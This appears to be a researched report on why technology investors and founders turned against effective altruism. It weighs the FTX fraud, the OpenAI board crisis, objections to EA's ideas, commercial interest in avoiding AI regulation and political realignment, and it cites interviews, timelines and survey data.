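# Why Silicon Valley turned against effective altruism: principle, commercial interest or political realignment

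## What is effective altruism, and how was it tied to Silicon Valley?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and time do the most good. It started among philosophers at Oxford and soon drew many recruits and some of its richest backers from the technology industry around San Francisco. An essay in The New Atlantis ranks it among the hottest ideas in tech circles in the 2010s. After late 2022 a growing number of founders and investors denounced it, and by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking it by name. Observers disagree about whether the main cause was the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the boardroom crisis at OpenAI, the movement's ideas, the cost of AI regulation to AI businesses, the industry's move to the political right, or the culture war over "wokeness".

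### Giving by evidence

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Ord's wife Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from that group and from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, coined the term "effective altruism" in 2012 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. They define it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, then acting on the answer.

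Much of the moral argument comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In a 1972 paper, he asked readers to imagine a child drowning in a pond in front of them, and argued that they could not discount a child dying on the other side of the world merely because of the distance. Effective altruists call this impartiality. They combine it with the factual claim that some charities achieve far more than others with the same resources. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, puts the difference at a hundredfold or even a thousandfold in some cases. If that is right, a donor's choice of charity can matter more than the amount they give.

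In practice, effective altruists look for problems that are large, neglected by others and possible to solve, and then compare costs. Malaria nets are the standard example. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that distributing them saves a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. The research behind such figures comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that more than 150,000 donors have used to direct over $2 billion.

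These numbers are estimates, and some are based on disputed studies. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) gives the example of deworming pills, which GiveWell recommended based on a 2004 study that other researchers later failed to replicate. GiveWell still sent deworming charities more than $12 million in 2022.

The 10% pledge grew slowly at first. Giving What We Can had 300 members in January 2013. By March 2022, when the movement was popular in the technology industry, the University of Oxford (2022) counted more than 7,000 pledgers in 95 countries, who had promised $2.5 billion and given more than $250 million. The count has since passed 11,200, so the industry's turn against the movement did not stop people from signing. According to Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income*, 48% of pledge donations in 2025 went to global health and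 wellbeing, 14% to reducing global catastrophic risks, 12% to animal welfare and the rest elsewhere.

Effective altruists count animal welfare among their causes because they extend impartiality to other species. Nearly 10 billion land animals live and die in American factory farms each year. Americans give around $5 billion a year to pet shelters but spend about $97 million on advocacy against factory farming, which effective altruists see as a clear example of a neglected problem. The Open Wing Alliance, a campaign with funding from the movement's donors, has won more than 2,500 corporate promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

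### Longtermism and AI safety

Singer's argument concerns distance in space. Many effective altruists extend it to distance in time, which leads them to longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a leading moral priority. The idea took hold early. GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014) reported that a popular view in the movement was that most of the people we can help are not yet born.

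The case for longtermism rests on how many people could live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses more than 10 trillion potential people, the Deccan Herald reports. If future people count as much as living ones and there could be so many of them, then even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction is worth more, in expectation, than almost anything a donor could do for people alive today. Longtermists therefore concentrate on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Their main concerns are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI.

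The weakness in this reasoning is that nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented the way a donor can count nets, so a small group of funders has great freedom to back the ideas it already likes. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made this complaint to MIT Technology Review. Longtermism is not hostile to technology itself, however. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the book that introduced the idea to the general public, MacAskill treats technological stagnation as a threat on a par with extinction, a view that could appeal to founders of rocket or software companies.

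AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serark harm, including loss of human control. It grew partly out of effective altruism and partly outside it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which was studying the long-term effects of AI before effective altruism had a name. Effective altruists drew on its research. Yudkowsky's writing also shaped the rationalists, an online community centred on the website LessWrong whose members try to think with less bias. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the worry about AI to a wide readership.

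Effective altruism added money and people. Coefficient Giving (2025), the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, says its grants "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 onwards, seven years before ChatGPT. That is a funder's account of its own importance, but few other donors were interested in the subject then. The foundation did not adopt all of the older group's views. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda, which it found unconvincing next to other approaches and hard to judge on technical quality. In 2017 it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years.

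Effective altruism and rationalism are easy to confuse because they share donors, group houses, websites and vocabulary. The New Atlantis essay calls Yudkowsky one of effective altruism's leaders and describes the movement and rationalism as virtually synonyms. In November 2026, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, distinguished the movement from AI safety. AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, Robinson told the news agency AFP in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), but "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has received much more money for many years. Robinson had every reason to stress the difference then, but the pledge figures support the point, at least for ordinary donors. Plenty of effective altruists care mainly about malaria or hens, and many people who work on AI safety have never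 belonged to the movement, though an attack on either group can still affect both.

### Money, staff and praise before November 2022

Effective altruism appealed to rich technologists because it let them apply to their giving the kind of measurement that had made them rich. David Callahan, editor of the website *Inside Philanthropy*, told MIT Technology Review that the movement offered an "off-the-shelf methodology" for being a sophisticated, data-driven funder.

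Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, was the most important of these donors. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up a foundation called Good Ventures. Good Ventures and GiveWell started Open Philanthropy as a partnership, and it became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By late 2025 the couple had given away more than $4 billion with Open Philanthropy's help, for malaria vaccine trials, housing reform, farm animals and AI. Open Philanthropy's spending on risks from advanced AI had reached $260 million by October 2022. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed $46 billion to the movement's causes between 2015 and 2021, but most of that was promised rather than given, as the couple's $4 billion total shows.

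Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave mainly to work on existential risk. He co-founded the Cambridge centre in 2012 and, as The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* notes, was a major donor to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom worked. Tallinn also backed MIRI, as did Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, and the investor Peter Thiel's foundation.

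Sam Bankman-Fried had the closest connection, having chosen his career on the movement's advice. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) recounts that in 2012 MacAskill urged him, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to take up "earning to give", or getting rich in order to donate. Bankman-Fried founded FTX, spoke of giving away 99% of the proceeds, and in 2022 opened the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill among its advisers. By June of that year the fund had made 262 grants and investments and had committed large sums to the movement's institutions. A political committee he set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon on pandemic preparedness and economic growth and lost the Democratic primary.

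The same donors invested in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff and led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Anthropic listed Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the participants. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022), Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, when the company had about 40 employees.

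OpenAI had taken the movement's money earlier, on unusual terms. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, began overseeing the laboratory's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the research the grant would fund. It reasoned that if AI capable of transforming society came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks, and that someone concerned with safety should have a say in its decisions.

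The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. It also recorded a disagreement between OpenAI, which had initially stressed distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy, which thought it might be wiser to keep some breakthroughs secure. The grant helped to pay for general research at a laboratory whose main work was advancing AI, which is evidence against the view that effective altruists simply wanted the technology stopped.

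Effective altruists also went to work at AI companies, sometimes after the movement's money had arrived and sometimes before. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, writes that many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do immense good and immense harm. People from the movement helped start teams at all three companies to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans intend. How far this made the companies part of effective altruism is disputed. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites *Time* reporting that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but adds that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. AFP describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's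 early days who now keeps his distance from it.

Some people praised the movement but gave it little else. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* reported that Musk recommended *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter in August 2022, writing, "This is a close match for my philosophy." MacAskill worried that the public would confuse longtermism with Musk's worldview. Musk endorsed a book about the far future and Thiel's foundation paid for research on AI, but neither act amounts to joining a movement that buys bed nets. Some of the people who later "turned against" effective altruism had never been part of it.

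In those years, the movement's critics were mostly outside the technology industry. MIT Technology Review interviewed several in October 2022, a month before FTX fell, including Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics, and Farhad Ebrahimi, who ran a foundation for communities hit by climate change. They objected that effective altruism let a few wealthy people decide what the world needed, and Gebru found it very strange to conclude that the best way to do good was to work on artificial general intelligence. In effect, they were complaining that the movement was too close to the technology billionaires. The magazine itself called the philosophy "a conservative project".

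### Who "Silicon Valley" is

In this dispute, "Silicon Valley" means founders, venture investors and the executives of AI laboratories, whose interests differ. Moskovitz and Tallinn made their first fortunes in social media and internet calls, respectively, so they could worry about AI without threatening the businesses that had made them rich. Venture investors profit when the young companies they back grow quickly, so a rule that burdens small AI developers costs them directly. Laboratory executives sell frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and a safety rule may hurt or help them depending on how it affects their rivals. Moskovitz and Tallinn also funded safety research while holding stakes in Anthropic, which made it easier for opponents to question their motives.

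A well-known investor's denunciation of effective altruism is poor evidence of what a laboratory's staff think. Many of the movement's adherents are engineers and researchers, who do not write their companies' political statements. Even industry leaders have split in public. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei were warning loudly about the dangers of AI, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, was accusing groups with links to effective altruism of pushing for regulation that would handicap the United States.

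### Timeline

- **November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried's fortune and the Future Fund collapse with it.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman as chief executive, then reinstates him within days.
- **July 2024:** Musk and the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorse Trump for president.
- **October 2025:** Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly accuses Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.
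- **September 2026:** The Defense Department posts "Americanism, not effective altruism" as senior officials attack the movement by name.

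## Who turned against it, when, and how could the explanations be told apart?

The technologists who attacked effective altruism by name were few but influential. The most visible group gathered around effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and was named in mockery of EA. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, names five well-known people who noticed the movement: the venture investor Marc Andreessen; Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator; Chris Prucha and Ciaran Lee, co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official. Some added "e/acc" to their online profiles.

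A label in a profile is weak evidence of hostility, though. One of e/acc's founders admitted that its launch was partly a joke. The two camps also knew each other, so part of this was a quarrel among acquaintances. Language Log's *Effective X* quotes Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis of November 2023, as saying that "EA and e/acc are mostly the same people".

### How broad was the turn?

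Nobody appears to have polled founders or investors about effective altruism. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 American adults about it between July and September 2024, but a sample of the general public includes too few venture capitalists to show what they think. There is little academic work either. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott note in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that critics have widely disparaged the movement's philosophy, but scholars have seldom studied how its philanthropy works in practice.

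Decisions about money and jobs would be better evidence than posts, because they require people to give something up. The growth in 10% pledges cannot show whether technology founders joined or left, because the total mixes engineers with doctors and teachers. The evidence on hiring is testimony rather than figures.

It is easier to show that investors did not all move to the right. VCs for Kamala, a group of venture capitalists who supported Kamala Harris for president in 2024, surveyed its signatories and found 95% in favour of visas for qualified start-up founders. The signatories chose to sign, so they do not represent investors in general, and the visa question did not measure their view of effective altruism. They are still useful as a comparison group, because if the move towards Trump caused the hostility, Harris's supporters should show much less of it.

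There is also evidence that much of the industry never turned against effective altruism. In the report that eNCA carried, AFP describes the movement as still growing and "deeply rooted in Silicon Valley", and attributes the attacks there to "some powerful voices". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, "We're on an up right now," pointing to attendance at a New York conference in mid-October 2026. But his job is to promote the movement, and one well-attended conference is a poor measure of its size.

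Critics who dislike both the movement and the AI companies complain that the two are still too close. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has become too friendly with AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The main charge in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) is that technologists use the philosophy to make themselves look good. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its share sale to bring the movement billions of dollars.

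All three articles are polemics, and Anthropic's leaders would reject Torres's description of the company. But they appeared between September and December 2026, when the movement's opponents in government were most vocal. If the industry as a whole had rejected effective altruism, it would have made little sense to accuse the two of being too close.

Quiet distancing, like Dario Amodei's, may have affected more people than the attacks did. Someone who drops the label has not necessarily changed their beliefs or become an opponent, but the movement loses a defender. Distancing and attacks may also have different causes. A scandal that made the name embarrassing could explain why supporters went silent, but not why an investor who never supported the movement attacked it.

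### The first hostile statements

Andreessen's record is the easiest to put dates on, and it starts before FTX fell. In *Marc Andreessen on Learning to Love the Humanities (Ep. 152)* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded on 14 April 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how much he worried about AI alignment. Andreessen accepted that people would misuse computers, as they had misused cars and writing, but he did not worry "at all" about machines turning on their makers. He said AI was "math" and "we'll be able to keep the math under control."

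This shows that he rejected a central worry of AI safety seven months before FTX's bankruptcy and two years before he endorsed Trump, but he was not yet attacking effective altruism, which he did not mention.

The name "e/acc" dates from 31 May 2022, according to Know Your Meme, a website that records internet culture. That day, a pseudonymous writer called "swarthy" published a newsletter that defined the idea and distinguished it from effective altruism. Another founder, "Beff Jezos", whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, wrote the next day that engineers had had enough of "technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be AI's gatekeepers.

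On 10 July 2022 Verdon and a third founder, "Bayeslord", posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It argues that over-regulation slows progress by suppressing the variety that lets a market adapt, and contrasts this view with the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). It criticises only the part of the movement that wanted to hold AI back, not charitable work such as providing malaria nets.

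These posts prove that some technologists were hostile to effective altruism before the fraud came to light, but not that this hostility was common or that anyone powerful shared it. Bayeslord later recalled early conversations with five or ten listeners, perhaps 20, at three or four in the morning.

Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's main donor, publicly blamed it within three days of FTX's bankruptcy filing on 11 November 2022. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) quotes him as writing that the movement either "encouraged Sam's unethical behavior" or gave him a convenient rationalisation, and that "Either is bad." But he did not leave, and he went on funding the movement's causes for years, so a count of harsh statements would overstate how many people turned against it.

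Andreessen's first known attack on the movement itself came on 3 March 2023, in a live audio discussion on Twitter with Verdon, Bayeslord and Amjad Masad, head of the coding company Replit. An unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), uses Andreessen's Twitter name, "pmarca". When Bayeslord described effective altruism as a form of Protestant guilt, Andreessen answered with Nietzsche's phrase "slave morality". He then attacked a "priestly class of intellectuals" who would theorise "in San Francisco or Oxford" about the best path for civilisation and then impose it. He heard "the communist impulse" in this, and cited Lenin, a fringe writer for 25 years before he ruled Russia, as a warning about people with grand theories.

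This was four months after FTX fell and more than eight before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Between then and the dismissal, Andreessen published two essays. The first, on 6 June 2023, described fear of AI as a moral panic (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*). The second, in October, put "existential risk" on a list of society's enemies (quoted in Axios, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*). On 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's dismissal, he posted "E/acc!" (Fortune, 2023). The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the board's effective altruism in an article that month.

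All of this happened before July 2024, when Andreessen endorsed Trump. E/acc also did not start out as a right-wing cause. *Tech Strikes Back* describes an informal Twitter poll that found its supporters split about evenly between left and right. The respondents are not a proper sample, but a movement of committed Trump supporters would be unlikely to produce that result.

The government's attacks came much later, in mid-September 2026 by Scribner's account. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes them as part of a pro-AI meme campaign. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, traces the feud to the Defense Department's post, which came "seemingly unprompted". Critics told Forlini that the campaign distracted from growing public concern about AI.

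On 14 September 2026 Shyam Sankar, an executive at the data company Palantir, called effective altruists "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age" in The Free Press. His essay, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), makes much the same comparison that Andreessen made three and a half years earlier. The alliance with Trump gave this argument a far larger audience but cannot have been its origin.

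The dates are less helpful for separating the effect of FTX's collapse from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. *Tech Strikes Back* argues that wealthy entrepreneurs had supported AI safety much as a financier might support the arts, out of goodwill and without serious engagement. ChatGPT then made AI the industry's most valuable prospect, and the people warning about it became a public force. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, called for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. A rise in hostility in 2023 is therefore equally consistent with a reaction to the fraud or to the new commercial stakes.

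This order of events holds for Andreessen and the founders of e/acc, but not necessarily for Elon Musk, Peter Thiel or David Sacks, each of whom may have had a different reason at a different time. Musk was still recommending William MacAskill's book in August 2022, so if he turned against effective altruism, he did so after e/acc had started mocking it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap but predict different behaviour. The table lists the behaviour to expect if each were the main cause.

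| Explanation | When hostility rises | Who turns | What they object to | What they do when their stated reason and their interest conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and bad governance | Soon after November 2022 and November 2023 | Former admirers, FTX's customers and backers, OpenAI's investors and staff | Deceit, and leaders or boards who answer to nobody | Hold their own companies and allies to the same standard |
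| Disagreement with the ideas | Before either scandal, or whenever the ideas gain influence | People with a record of contrary views, whether or not they invest in AI | Particular claims, such as duties to future people or the danger of AI takeover | Keep to the argument when it costs them money or allies |
| Commercial interest | When a pause, a licensing scheme or a safety law looks likely | Investors and companies that the rule would burden | Regulation and the people who ask for it, seldom global health charity | Drop the argument, and support rules that hurt their rivals |
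| Political realignment | Around and after the endorsements of July 2024 | People who moved to Trump's side, and few of Harris's supporters | The movement's ties to Democrats | Follow the administration, even towards more state control of AI |
| Culture war | During disputes over "wokeness" in companies and AI systems | People who already campaigned against it, in AI or elsewhere | Moralising, guilt and political bias in AI | Accept rules against "woke AI" that burden their own companies |

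Timing can rule out a cause for a particular person. For example, the OpenAI crisis cannot explain what Andreessen said eight months before it. Timing is much weaker evidence for a cause, because so much happened in the same few months and a later event can strengthen an existing dislike.

People who lacked one of the motives also help tell the explanations apart. Andreessen's firm did not lose money on FTX. It had backed the rival exchange Coinbase, which ruled out an investment in FTX (Fortune, 2022). If anger at FTX's fraud drove the turn, its victims should have been angrier than a bystander like Andreessen. Investors with no stake in AI offer a similar check on the commercial explanation, as Harris's supporters do on the political one.

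Critics' objections are hard to interpret, since a critic can pick whichever one will persuade an audience. The objections a critic leaves out can reveal more. A critic who rejected evidence-based giving would object to GiveWell's estimates or the 10% pledge, while one who feared regulation would have no reason to mention them.

The last column offers the strongest test, but cases that fit it are rare because principle and interest often coincide, as they did in Andreessen's June 2023 essay. He argued that companies should be free to build AI quickly, and that governments should prevent regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance to keep out rivals. His firm invests in start-ups, which benefit from both policies, so the essay cannot show whether principle or interest moved him. A useful case would be his response to a rule that he thought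 wrong but that protected a company he partly owned.

Moskovitz's tweet comes closer. His reputation was tied to effective altruism, and he could have protected it by treating Sam Bankman-Fried as a lone criminal. He criticised the movement anyway, which is good reason to think he meant it.

### Why motives are hard to read

Andreessen may sincerely believe that fear of AI is foolish and also profit when other people come to agree. He may even have invested in AI because he thought it was safe and valuable. His holdings show that he had a motive, but not whether he would have said the same without them.

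Working in venture capital can also shape an investor's sincere beliefs. In the interview with Cowen, Andreessen explained that in his business, rejecting a company that succeeds is a much bigger mistake than backing one that fails. An investor can lose only the money put in, while a missed winner might have returned hundreds of times as much. People who worry about existential risk see too much caution as the smaller mistake, because a needless delay does some harm but an extinction cannot be reversed. Someone who has spent decades losing out through excessive caution may find this reasoning absurd, and it would be hard to say whether commerce or conviction was responsible.

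In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) studied technology entrepreneurs and argued that an industry's elites can share distinctive political preferences partly because they share predispositions. If so, founders might dislike regulators by temperament, including regulators who pose no threat to their companies. AI investors' opposition to AI rules would then look like self-interest even if it had another cause.

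Several causes can also be present at once, even if any one of them would have been enough on its own. Nearly all the explanations appear in the March 2023 discussion. Verdon said that he and his friends had started by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", which they saw as a drive to control other people's lives. Bayeslord called Bankman-Fried "a perfect example" of the movement's flawed reasoning, and thought his fall had ended its hopes of gaining influence through donations to Democrats. The group worried about limits on computer chips and licences for training models, which would hurt AI businesses. Verdon also complained that companies had become "woke" because they were too rich to suffer for it.

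The speakers would probably have been hostile even if any one of these grievances were removed, so it is a mistake to look for a single cause, but we can still ask which grievance came first and which made their view spread. Bayeslord, for example, recalled being alarmed by Bankman-Fried before FTX fell, when Bankman-Fried seemed to be gaining political power. Around that time, Bayeslord was also interpreting a paper by Nick Bostrom as a call for worldwide surveillance. The founders of e/acc already feared Bankman-Fried because of his success, and the fraud gave them a better argument against him.

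## Did the FTX fraud cause the turn?

Besides accepting Sam Bankman-Fried's donations, effective altruists suggested the career he chose, joined his first company and helped to finance it. Critics therefore had a real case against the movement after FTX collapsed. It is less clear that this case motivated the technologists who later attacked the movement.

### From "earning to give" to bankruptcy

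Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street after William MacAskill talked him into "earning to give". In autumn 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes Alameda as an effective altruist project from the start, whose founders planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who gave to the movement, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

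Bankman-Fried started FTX in spring 2019, and its success meant the movement could expect more money than it had ever had. In less than nine months of 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave over $160 million to the movement's causes, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. MacAskill said in an interview that year that the fund could be "an enormous inflection point for EA".

FTX, an exchange, was supposed to keep its customers' deposits safe. Prosecutors alleged that from 2019 Bankman-Fried spent billions of dollars of these deposits on Alameda's trades, his own investments, political donations and charity. In early November 2022 doubts about FTX's finances spread, and it ran short of cash. Fortune (2022) reported that a rival exchange, Binance, signed a non-binding agreement to buy FTX and backed out a day later. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with more than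 $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### Why the fraud could count against the ideas

The case against the movement's ideas begins with risk. People who spend money on themselves get less out of each extra million, so they have good reason to protect what they have. A donor who wants to fund the world's most pressing problems can always use more, and so may prefer a gamble with a high average payoff even if it will probably end in ruin. According to *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024), people who left Alameda in 2018 made a similar complaint, calling Bankman-Fried reckless and saying he wanted to double down rather than accept a lower return.

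To justify stealing, and not just taking big risks, Bankman-Fried would also have had to believe that honesty matters only for its consequences, so that enough good could outweigh a broken promise. One reader who replied to MacAskill's post argued that this reasoning did help to motivate the fraud, and that effective altruists had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That statistic is weak because one or two cases can make up a tenth of a short list. The argument about motive is more serious, but it depends on what Bankman-Fried was thinking, and people also commit fraud for ordinary reasons.

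Leaders of the movement had seen the danger in general terms. Before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, described maximisation as "perilous" in the title of an essay.

They also had specific warnings about Bankman-Fried. In April 2018 four Alameda executives asked him to resign and offered to buy him out. In a planning document that TIME reviewed, they accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, so they left, along with about half of the 30 staff. Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, according to people who knew of the conversations. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, recalled that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side".

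Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but MacAskill continued to support him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

These events gave technologists a good reason to lose respect for the movement, whatever they thought about AI. Its leaders claimed to be unusually careful with evidence, yet they seem to have discounted evidence about their most generous new donor. Musk had another reason, because MacAskill had personally vouched for Bankman-Fried to him.

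### The movement's replies and reviews

MacAskill condemned the fraud within days. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist should "strongly oppose" the idea that the ends justify the means, and cited passages from the movement's books to show that this position was not new. He also conceded that he had probably been wrong to regard worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas as speculative. The passages he cited show that the movement's leading writers did not endorse fraud, but they cannot show how a young trader understood the same arguments.

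MacAskill addressed the warnings in 2024, after lawyers had advised him for over a year not to speak. He said he had heard about a dispute over bad management, from people who expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX did extremely well and attracted leading investors, he concluded that the critics had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of those critics later advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX. One reader pointed out that this account omits the ethical complaints prominent in TIME's reporting. Another said people's willingness to work with FTX proved little, because it brought them closer to the money.

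Nobody appears to have foreseen the fraud. None of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had warned of a specific crime. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by an early Alameda employee, notes that those who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of how it treated its customers. But some people worried about FTX for other reasons. A commenter on MacAskill's post had estimated in November 2021 that customers had a 10% chance per year of losing money, expecting hacks or bad investments rather than fraud. The commenter tried to discuss the risks with others in the movement and found many of them too busy or not interested.

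Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, hired the law firm Mintz to carry out the main internal review. Mintz's investigators interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) reported that the investigators found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the crime. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified that only they and he knew. Effective Ventures also paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

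After its own inquiry, Britain's charity regulator announced in May 2024 that it had found no improper conduct by the trustees of the British charity (Charity Commission, 2024). But it found that they had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest, and that two of them had links to the FTX Foundation. It was not always clear whether those two were acting for the charity or for its funder.

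Neither inquiry explained why leaders had trusted Bankman-Fried after the warnings, which was the critics' main question. Effective Ventures did not publish Mintz's detailed findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from its board over the handling of the crisis, said that some leaders had ignored warning signs. *We need an independent investigation* reports that she called for an outside inquiry with public results. Zachary Robinson, who ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that the organisation had made mistakes but did not plan to investigate further. By then it had replaced every board member, introduced background checks on large donors and begun to shut down.

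### What happened to the movement's reputation

The damage was greatest among effective altruists themselves. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 of them for its *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. Their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being before the crisis. About 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with it publicly. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles, while 66% disagreed.

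A year later, a smaller survey of 398 people found that satisfaction had slipped a little further, from 6.99 to 6.77. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* found that 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting the movement's projects or ideas. Both surveys probably understate the loss, because people who had left were less likely to answer. But they suggest that many supporters dropped the label because of FTX without changing their beliefs. This may explain some of the quiet distancing in the technology industry.

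Few outsiders seem to have associated effective altruism with FTX. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities interviewed 233 students who had heard of effective altruism. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), only 13 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the movement was or where they had heard of it. Those questions did not ask for an opinion, so some of the others may have thought less of the movement without saying so.

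The scandal did not make the movement famous either. The polls in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) found no dramatic rise in awareness between May 2022 and October 2023. Rethink Priorities estimated from a larger survey of about 5,600 American adults, conducted from February to April 2025, that only 1–2% really knew what effective altruism was. Of these, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively.

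Among people in that survey who clearly understood effective altruism, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower than those who had not, at 4.4 against 5.6 on average. The scandal may well be the reason, but the comparison covers only about 56 people, one per cent of the 5,600 surveyed, and those who had heard of FTX may also follow technology news and have heard other criticisms of the movement. Most founders and investors in Silicon Valley will have heard of both FTX and effective altruism, so if knowing about FTX does lower people's opinion of the movement, the fraud would have hurt it far more there than in the country at large.

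The loss of standing was temporary. The Centre for Effective Altruism says that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in the first year of its new strategy. This recovery would be hard to explain if the fraud were still driving people away. Yet attacks on the movement intensified afterwards.

### How investors behaved

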